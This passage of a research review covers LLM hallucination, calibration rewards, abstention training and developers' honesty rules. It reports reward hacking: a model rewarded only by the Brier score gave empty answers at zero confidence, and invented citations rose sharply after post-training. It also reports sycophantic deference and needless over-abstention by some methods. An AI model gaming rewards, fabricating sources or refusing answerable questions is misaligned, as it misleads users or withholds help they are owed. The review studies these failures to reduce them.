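Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, criticises OpenAI's preprint for naming both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination without separating them empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8 per cent before post-training and 56.7 per cent after it. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in the post-trained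 models but not in the base models overall.

One would expect this if training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had predicted that invention would increase most on the questions where it was most tempting, and it did not. Ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model trained to follow instructions will try to supply citations when asked. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is responsible would require changing it during training.

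Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and one has since left. Blaming shared leaderboards is convenient for the company, because its own training choices also affect how often its models guess. These ties don't weaken the proof, and the experiment's code is public, but they are a reason to want independent evidence for the causal claim.

### Which penalty to use

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. This limits what an open rubric can measure, because a model could follow every stated threshold and still guess freely when a user states none. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

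No single penalty for wrong answers would suit every question, because some errors do more harm than others. An invented meaning for an abbreviation, for example, usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. The choice of penalty can also change which model ranks first. With the rubric stated and no consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score of the four models at penalties of 0, 1 and 3, but the worst at 9. A leaderboard based on one penalty would not show this change, which is a good reason to report results across several, as Kalai and colleagues suggest.

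Their scoring also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It has none for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1998", which may be more useful than abstaining. They say it would be desirable to adapt existing tests to handle such answers.

### Adding a calibration score

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense proposed that every benchmark result come with a calibration score and that major leaderboards add a column for it. They want peer reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. They also point out that poor calibration can distort research as well as mislead users, because researchers use models to grade other models, write training data and choose examples.

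A calibration column and an error penalty would reward different behaviour. Suppose o4-mini had attached "21 per cent confident" to every SimpleQA answer it gave. Since 21 per cent of those answers were right, its expected calibration error would have been about zero, and its accuracy would still have been higher than GPT-5-mini's. It would have given about as many wrong answers as before, but with low stated confidence. An error penalty would instead have favoured withholding most of them.

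Kalai and colleagues prefer withholding an answer in many cases, because some users ignore low-confidence warnings. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the two proposals compatible. Reporting both would show how often a model is wrong and how well it warns users. However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's proposal is ready only for tests with answers that graders can mark right or wrong, not for long free-form replies.

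A few evaluations now go beyond accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error next to accuracy, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Some newer benchmarks also penalise errors. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' own reports on recent models still omit calibration.

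## Training models to state and act on their uncertainty

Developers can use error penalties and calibration scores in training rewards as well as to evaluate finished models. The Brier score, for example, is a proper scoring rule, which means it favours honest reporting. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added the Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers and trained models to write out their reasoning, then an answer, then a confidence figure.

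### A reward for being right and candid

Let q be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is therefore highest when q equals p, where it is p². If an answer is 60 per cent likely to be right, the model's expected score is 0.36 if it states 60 per cent but only 0.20 if it states 100 per cent. Since p² grows with p, the model also maximises its expected score by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

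That second incentive can easily disappear. Suppose a model can give answer A, which is 60 per cent likely to be right, answer B, which is 30 per cent likely, or deliberate nonsense. The table gives the expected reward for each if the model reports its confidence honestly. The last column uses the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, instead of the Brier score.

| Answer | Correctness plus Brier | Brier alone | Correctness plus logarithmic |
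|---|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| B (30%) | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Nonsense (0%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model is rewarded only by the Brier score, its best choice is to give a nonsense answer with zero confidence, because it can be certain that the answer is wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Combining the logarithmic score with a point for each right answer also fails, because the score's penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh that point. Under this reward, a model scores higher on average by giving nonsense with zero confidence than by giving any answer less than about 65 per cent likely to be right.

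The failure also appeared in a toy experiment, where a model received up to five draws from a random source with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next draw. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every time. When trained with the Brier score, it kept predicting, was right 34 per cent of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On ordinary questions, though, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not fail this way and did only slightly worse than the one trained with the Brier score.

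The reward does not teach a model to abstain. A blind guess at a birthday, given with an honest statement of confidence, still has an expected reward slightly above zero, so the model loses nothing by guessing. One test question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The winner was Annick Bricaud. A model trained only for correctness wrongly named Laurence C. Smith with 100 per cent confidence. The model trained with the new reward was also wrong, naming a "Dr. David W. Schiedek", but it gave 25 per cent confidence and remarked that he was not well known in the field.

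### Comparison with ordinary correctness rewards

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question and removed one or both of the necessary ones in two thirds of the cases, so it often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They compared this model with one trained only for correctness, both on its own and with a classifier, a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether each answer is right. The last two columns average six tasks that none of the models trained on.

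| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE / AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 / 0.68 |

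The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. The comparison with the correctness reward somewhat favors the new reward, because the model trained on correctness alone was not trained to state a confidence and the researchers had to ask it for one afterwards. The classifier is a stronger baseline and came close on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was clearly lower on the other tasks, and it requires running two models.

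Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its doubts lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the reward had an ECE of 0.03, which rose only to 0.09 when it skipped this analysis.

Training on 15,000 maths problems gave a similar result. Accuracy was 72.7 per cent, compared with 72.9 per cent with the correctness reward, and ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26. The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B, where ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.38. With the newer Qwen3-8B the gain was smaller. ECE was 0.23 instead of 0.36, and AUROC was only 0.58.

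### Transfer to new tasks

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for the two models trained on HotpotQA:

| Task | Accuracy with Brier reward | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, correctness plus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
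| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The correctness-trained model's ECE nearly equals its error rate on every task, as happens when a model always reports full confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that it scored well on CommonsenseQA only because the questions were easy enough for full confidence to be nearly right.

The model trained with the Brier score was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for overconfidence, so most of its calibration error there must be underconfidence. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was low, so most of the error there must be overconfidence. The model seems to have learned roughly how often it was right on its training questions, and to have adjusted too little when new questions were much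 easier or harder. Its confidence also partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 on CommonsenseQA and 0.60 on SimpleQA, against 0.50 for the other model on both.

Its confidence figures were also sometimes inconsistent with one another. When it gave different answers to the same question, its confidence in them added up to about 100 per cent on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks the total was often over 100 per cent, though by less than the correctness-trained model's total.

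### One confidence figure for every threshold

A user who wants only answers with at least 90 per cent certainty needs a model that acts on its confidence as well as stating it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to train this behaviour directly in Qwen3-4B, a post-trained model with 4 billion parameters. They put a randomly chosen confidence threshold t in each prompt and rewarded the model by the threshold rule, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error.

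The model abstained more as training went on, but it did not learn to follow the threshold in the prompt and abstained about equally often at every value. It declined too many questions even at t = 0, where it should answer everything, and it still gave wrong answers at t = 1. This fits Moon's finding that a stated threshold has little effect on small models, and it suggests that training on the rule may not be enough to change this.

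Their second approach takes the decision away from the model. The model always answers and states a confidence q, and a line of ordinary code withholds the answer if q is below t. To train it, Wu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and averaged them over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a right answer, the average is

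∫₀^q 1 dt + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = 2q − q²

and for a wrong one it is −q². These are exactly the rewards that Damani and colleagues used. So their formula, which looks like a somewhat arbitrary sum of accuracy and calibration, is also the average reward from users with every possible tolerance for error.

The other confidence estimate is a by-product of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward the model will get. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction at the end of the answer estimates the probability that the answer is right.

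Wu and colleagues trained on maths problems and tested on SimpleQA and BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. They gave the larger models no extra training and asked them for a confidence figure. Each table cell lists accuracy when the model always answers, then a smoothed version of ECE, then AUROC.

| Model | BeyondAIME | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29% / 0.632 / 0.715 | 6% / 0.821 / 0.561 |
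| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 40% / 0.177 / 0.902 | 6% / 0.459 / 0.704 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic's estimate | 39% / 0.061 / 0.881 | 3% / 0.665 / 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% / 0.431 / 0.699 | 55% / 0.451 / 0.556 |
| GPT-5 | 68% / 0.160 / 0.706 | 44% / 0.098 / 0.838 |

On the maths problems, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did. Ordinary correctness training also raised the small model's accuracy, to 36 per cent, but left its calibration error at 0.560. The critic's good figures come from the same kind of training, so the information needed for reliable confidence estimates was available during training even when the model did not learn to state it.

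Wu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model abstains below the threshold, averaged over all thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, the small model's gain was 0.802 and GPT-5's was 0.207. But the small model started from a much worse ratio. Combining its gain with its accuracy gives about 1.5 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. A user who wants the remaining answers to be reliable would therefore still choose GPT-5.

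They also report that the error rate falls to zero at t = 1, where the rule withholds every answer with a stated confidence below 100 per cent. A model trained with this reward has little reason ever to claim exactly 100 per cent. If it never does, it abstains on every question, and its zero error rate is no more meaningful than that of a program that always replies "I don't know". The intermediate thresholds are more informative. A model passes there if at least a share t of its remaining answers is right. Both of the small model's estimates nearly passed across the range, but the larger models fell short at the highest thresholds.

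The paper describes calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects, and the rise in AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.561 to 0.704 supports this. The paper also says the small model's calibration error on SimpleQA is on a par with that of models like Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is too generous, because the small model's error of 0.459 matches Gemini's but is well above Grok 4's 0.307. The small model is right only 6 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence is still far too high. Stating 6 per cent confidence for every answer would have given a much lower calibration error.

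### Doubt about single steps

All of these experiments need a way to check each answer during training. HotpotQA and the maths sets have short reference answers, but a biography has no final answer that a program can compare with a reference. Developers could ask people to judge such texts instead, but this brings back the problem that people may prefer a false answer.

Wu and colleagues moved towards longer answers by having the model state its confidence in every step of a written solution. They still checked only the final result, so the figures for the steps have to be combined into one. If they are multiplied, ten steps at 80 per cent each give 11 per cent, so a model can get a suitably low total without identifying the faulty step. If the combined figure is instead the lowest of the ten, the model can reach 11 per cent only by giving some step 11 per cent.

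Taking the lowest value worked better than multiplying. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, AUROC for steps rose from 0.617 before training to 0.788 with the lowest value and 0.741 with multiplication. The critic was no use for identifying incorrect steps because its estimate dropped when the solution ran into a contradiction, not at the earlier step that had caused it.

This is encouraging, but a mathematical solution is an unusually favourable kind of long answer. One wrong step usually makes the result wrong, so checking the result gives evidence about every step. A biography can't be checked this way, because a wrong date doesn't make its other claims wrong.

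### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. Their method, *CALIBER*, samples several attempts at each problem. It rewards the first estimate for being close to the share of attempts that succeed, and the second for being close to 1 if that attempt is correct and 0 if it is not. Both rewards use squared error, and the model also earns a point for a correct answer.

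They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems and reimplemented earlier methods, including the reward from Damani and colleagues, under the same conditions. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC, for the confidence the model stated after reasoning.

| Test and model size | Correctness reward | Correctness plus Brier | *CALIBER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.028 / 0.806 |
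| Maths, 30B | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
| GPQA, 7B | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.093 / 0.585 |
| GPQA, 30B | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.317 / 0.674 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 0.789 / 0.627 | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 0.942 / 0.506 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

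On maths, *CALIBER* lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in the smaller model and less than two in the larger. Its advantage over the simpler reward on maths almost disappeared at 30 billion parameters. Finlay and colleagues chose which training checkpoint to report based on its results on the same maths questions, so the maths figures are a little optimistic for every method.

The results on other subjects are more informative, because the researchers did not base any choices on them. *CALIBER* had the lower ECE in all six cases. The simpler reward also left the 30-billion-parameter model less accurate on GPQA, with 43 per cent of answers correct, against 60 per cent with the correctness reward and 58 per cent with *CALIBER*. On SimpleQA, all the models got only about 5 per cent of answers right, and their stated confidence was much higher than that.

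To test whether the pairing of targets matters, the researchers swapped them, so that the first figure had to predict a single attempt and the second the average. On maths, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated with the swapped targets. On the three other subjects, both models were better calibrated with the original pairing, often by a wide margin. On GPQA, for example, the larger model had an ECE of 0.025 with the original targets and 0.143 with the swapped ones. It is unclear why a better estimate before reasoning should improve the estimate after it. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first figure makes the model respond to the subject and difficulty of the question before a particular line of reasoning can mislead it.

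The reasoning changed the model's confidence only slightly. On unfamiliar subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 4 when it was wrong.

### Learning to abstain, and abstaining too much

None of the successful methods so far has the model itself decline to answer. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained that behaviour directly in models that answer from retrieved documents. Each question came with five Wikipedia passages, and the model could give a short answer or say "I don't know".

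The model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a penalty in both cases. The penalty is half the squared difference between the outcome and the model's confidence, measured as the average probability of its tokens rather than a figure it states. The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. If eight attempts gave an answer and only one was right, the method estimates a 98 per cent probability that the model's true accuracy on the question is below one half, and the reward for abstaining is 0.48. If seven of the eight were right, the reward for abstaining is −0.48. Nobody has to label in advance which questions the model can answer.

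Zhang and colleagues report precision, the share of given answers that are right, and "truthfulness", the share of all questions that the model does not answer wrongly. Their method beat nearly every alternative on these measures. But a model that always abstains has perfect truthfulness, so the table uses their figures to work out the percentages of all questions that Llama 3 8B got right, got wrong and left unanswered. TruthRL is an earlier method with fixed rewards of 1, −1 and 0 for these outcomes.

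| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 49 / 50 / 0 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 61 / 0 |
| TruthRL | 34 / 19 / 47 | 68 / 19 / 13 | 25 / 23 / 53 |
| *CalibraRL* | 27 / 12 / 61 | 61 / 15 / 24 | 21 / 16 / 64 |

On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, *CalibraRL* removed about three quarters of the wrong answers and nearly half of the right ones. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Compared with TruthRL, it gave 7 fewer right answers and 7 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so it is better only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good. With a penalty of one point per error, the two methods tie on average for Llama, and *CalibraRL* scores higher for Qwen2.5-7B, by 20.9 points to 15.4.

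Some of this abstention was unnecessary even before training. The researchers sampled more replies to questions that the original Llama model had answered with "I don't know", and for some of these questions, most of the replies that gave an answer were right. The adaptive reward is supposed to discourage unnecessary abstention, but *CalibraRL* still abstained more than TruthRL on all three sets for Llama. Replacing the adaptive reward with a fixed reward of zero changed the average precision by less than two points, so the added complexity seems to contribute little.

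The paper also reports that ECE fell by 30.8 per cent on average, but Zhang and colleagues calculated it only on the questions the model chose to answer, and training changed that set. For Llama on Natural Questions, ECE fell from 0.318 to 0.193 while precision rose from 43 to 69 per cent. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence in the answers it gave rose from about 75 to 88 per cent. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because the model stopped answering many questions it would have got wrong, which is useful. As with the other methods, transfer was uneven. A model trained on TriviaQA gave more right than wrong answers on Natural Questions but slightly more wrong than right on HotpotQA.

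### A default refusal that familiarity switches off

These experiments measure whether a model abstains at the right times, but not how it decides to abstain. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of this decision process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that had already learned to decline many questions it could not answer. The researchers broke down the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features strengthen or weaken others.

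The researchers found that the model declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something, and pushes the model towards saying that it lacks information. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people become active and suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "basketball". For an invented name, Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses them and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model said quite consistently that he plays chess.

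Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar signals that distinguish known from unknown names. Strengthening these signals could make a model refuse questions about people it knew or invent details about people it did not.

Anthropic found that this mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The default refusal switches off, and the model makes up a plausible answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about one less famous researcher. The "known" features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them eventually made Claude decline.

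This may help explain why errors often concern moderately familiar subjects, and it supports Yona and colleagues' doubt that a model can judge well enough when to abstain. A signal that the model recognises a person is much coarser than a probability that a particular claim is true. The rewards described above penalise confidence in individual answers, so they might teach a model to use a finer signal, but nobody has yet traced the circuits of a model trained that way.

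The account is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Large commercial models

The models in the training experiments had between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Anthropic describes its own training against hallucination qualitatively, as "relatively successful (though imperfect)". Wu and colleagues' SimpleQA tests provide the most useful comparison of commercial models here. GPT-5 had the lowest calibration error (0.098) and the highest AUROC (0.838). So a large model can state fairly reliable confidence about obscure facts, although these tests can't show which part of its training is responsible.

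Larger or more accurate models are not necessarily better at judging their own uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5, but its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about the same share correctly with written reasoning (31 per cent) as without it (30 per cent), but its calibration error was 0.200 with reasoning and 0.318 without. The main benefit of reasoning on these questions was therefore a better estimate of which answers to trust.

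## Staying truthful while following instructions

A model that judged its own reliability perfectly could still mislead people if it left out its doubts whenever someone told it to. Developers want their models to be steerable, so that users and the businesses that build products on a model can change its behaviour by instruction. The rules in OpenAI's early 2025 post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* allow both groups to override most default behaviour within limits that the company sets. Most instructions don't affect whether a model's answers are truthful, but some do, and the model has to tell them apart.

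### What an instruction may change

The threshold rule suggests which instructions a model can follow while staying truthful. A user may set any confidence threshold for answering. A pharmacist might want no answer below 95 per cent, while someone preparing for a pub quiz might want every guess. The open rubrics described earlier set the threshold in the same way. Instructions about tone, format or role need not affect the threshold or the model's confidence in its answer. An instruction undermines truthfulness when it changes that confidence without supplying evidence, or makes the model present a doubtful answer as certain.

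One can check whether an instruction has changed a model's factual claims by asking the same question without the instruction. A model playing a pirate should name the same capital of Australia as it does without the persona. If a model told to sell headphones says the battery lasts 20 hours, but says 12 when asked plainly, the instruction has changed its answer. The check does not catch omissions. A sales assistant that mentions only a product's real advantages is not hallucinating, but it may well leave the customer with a false impression.

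Following instructions can also make a model more accurate. Hu and colleagues gave four models 500 everyday questions in which a tempting option broke a condition stated in the prompt. Their motivating example is a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Closer attention to the prompt would have prevented such errors, which Gemini made on 3.6 per cent of the 500 questions, GPT on 8.8, Claude on 16.2 and DeepSeek on 36.4.

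### A novelist, a wrong date and a ban on "I don't know"

If a novelist asks for a chapter in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo, the model should write it without hedging, because the novelist won't take the story as a claim about 1815. If the novelist then asks whether the farmhouse in the chapter really stood on the battlefield, the answer is a factual claim and needs the usual care. This change is hard to detect, particularly when one request calls for both fiction and fact, such as a novel with a historical afterword.

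A user who insists on a wrong date is a harder case. If someone says that the first Moon landing was in 1968, the model should say that it was in 1969 and keep to that when the user repeats the claim. But a model that never gave way would also be wrong, because users sometimes know better. Suppose that users insist on a different date 10 per cent of the time when the model is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If the model was 80 per cent sure of its date, its confidence after the user insists should be

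(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.40

The user is now more likely to be right than the model. If the model's initial confidence had been 99.9 per cent, as it might be about the Moon landing, the same calculation would lower it only to 99.4 per cent. Whether the model should defer therefore depends on its initial confidence, and a poorly calibrated model will keep or change its answer at the wrong times. Rewarding agreement for its own sake, as in Sahoo's experiment, trains a model to defer regardless of its confidence.

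Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant and forbids it to say "I don't know". The shop may only want to avoid leaving customers without help. In that case, the model can say that its information does not cover the question and give a number to call, or it can offer a best guess and label it as one. If the shop also forbids these responses and demands an unqualified answer every time, the model cannot both follow the instruction and stay truthful. If it complies, it will hallucinate on nearly every question where it can only guess blindly, however well its developer trained it.

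### What developers ask for in writing

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026 has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as the reason that models increasingly face situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

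According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in this version of the Model Spec includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Users and developers may ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. This fits the wrong-date case well, since a user who insists on a date is not asking for a story in which the date is different. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company had already revised its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

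A model can put faithfulness first without telling people what they want to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that criticises models which optimise "for immediate approval" and warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should raise facts the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. This suggests that the model should say the date on the user's invitation is wrong, but may still include it if the user wants.

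The ban on "I don't know" is less clear because it depends on how the rules rank. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz distinguishes user-level principles, which a user can override explicitly, from weaker guidelines, which context alone can override. In the early-2025 version, which he reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Do not lie" was a user-level principle but "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds that the company's own customisation of its products should never override anything above a guideline. This ranking protects more firmly against lying than against sounding too sure. Most hallucinations are cases of sounding too sure, since the model has no settled belief to lie about.

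In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that is stricter on this point. It treats honesty as nearly an absolute constraint and rules out even white lies. Under it, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. These rules cover only sincere assertions, so a role-play or persuasive essay that the user requests does not break them. Businesses may give Claude a persona or restrict the subjects it discusses, but may not have it deceive users with false information. The shop could therefore forbid the words "I don't know", but requiring confident answers to every question would conflict with the constitution.

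Mowshowitz describes the broader difference as OpenAI's rules of action versus Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and he thinks the October update widened it. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. That worry is fair here, because the shop's case is difficult, unlike the novelist's.

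A developer's written rules are not evidence that its models follow them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Spec as a target, and OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models do not yet fully reflect it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported overall compliance of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates cover the whole Spec, including tone and personality, so they are weak evidence about honesty in particular. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

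### Making truth one of the preferences

Ordinary preference training rewards truth only as far as raters notice it, so an obvious remedy is to make the preference data favour true answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled several answers to each prompt, split each answer into separate claims and scored the answer by the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. In a second version, they used the model's own confidence in each claim instead of Wikipedia. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to favour the higher-scoring answers. At 7 billion parameters, the share of false claims was 58 per cent lower than for Meta's chat version of Llama 2 in biographies and 40 per cent lower in answers to medical questions.

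The version without Wikipedia requires fewer resources, but it cannot correct an error that the model makes confidently every time. Both versions can also reward shorter, less informative answers. A biography with 24 true claims out of 30 scores 80 per cent, while one with five claims, all true, scores 100 per cent. Training will push the model toward the second, although it contains 19 fewer true claims.

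*FLAME* (2024), by Lin, Gao and colleagues, found that ordinary post-training often made models less factual, for two reasons. The human-written answers used in supervised fine-tuning may contain facts the model does not know, and the rewards used afterwards favour long, detailed replies. Their method first separates requests for facts from other requests. For the factual ones, it fine-tunes the model on its own answers, then adds preference pairs that reward factual accuracy. Other requests, such as those for a poem or a plan, get the usual training. The resulting models were more factual and followed instructions about as well as before. The method depends on sorting requests correctly, which is easy for a question about someone's birthday but harder for a request for a novel with a historical afterword.

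Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, extended the approach to models that reason before answering, using reinforcement learning on answers generated during training. Models rewarded only for the share of true claims learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers, much as expected from the arithmetic above. The researchers therefore added rewards for detail and relevance. Averaged over six tests of long answers, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points, answers became 23 per cent more detailed and overall helpfulness did not decline. This is stronger evidence than a gain in accuracy alone, because a model cannot reduce hallucinations and add detail just by saying less. The method still requires an automatic fact-checker during training, and the model will also learn to give answers that the checker mistakenly scores highly.

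### Limiting what fine-tuning overwrites

Another approach keeps the usual training data but limits how far training can change the model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in 2022, used the penalty discussed earlier for diverging from the starting model. RLHF still made the model worse at some standard tasks, such as translation and reading comprehension. Raising the penalty did not fully solve this. Mixing in ordinary next-token training on the original training text worked better, and raters liked the resulting model just as much. However, these tests measured general ability, and a model can keep its abilities while losing particular facts.

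Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know makes it hallucinate more about facts it does know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They asked each model every question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

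Most of the reported results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, but models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed similar trends. In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the left-out facts peaked at 93 per cent. As it began to learn the new facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained only known facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

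The simplest remedy is to update only part of the network. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning.

| What training updated | New facts | Known facts in the training data | Known facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
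| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Everything, with known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the format without disturbing its other knowledge, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. That suits a developer who only wants to change how a model responds.

For developers who also want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a frozen copy, and then continue on the full data with a second term in the loss:

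L = L_task + λ × L_distill

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from those of the frozen copy. With λ = 1, accuracy on the left-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and on the new facts the model ended less than 1.5 points behind ordinary fine-tuning. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving accuracy on the left-out facts between 78 and 84 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for self-distillation.

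#### Why new facts damage old ones

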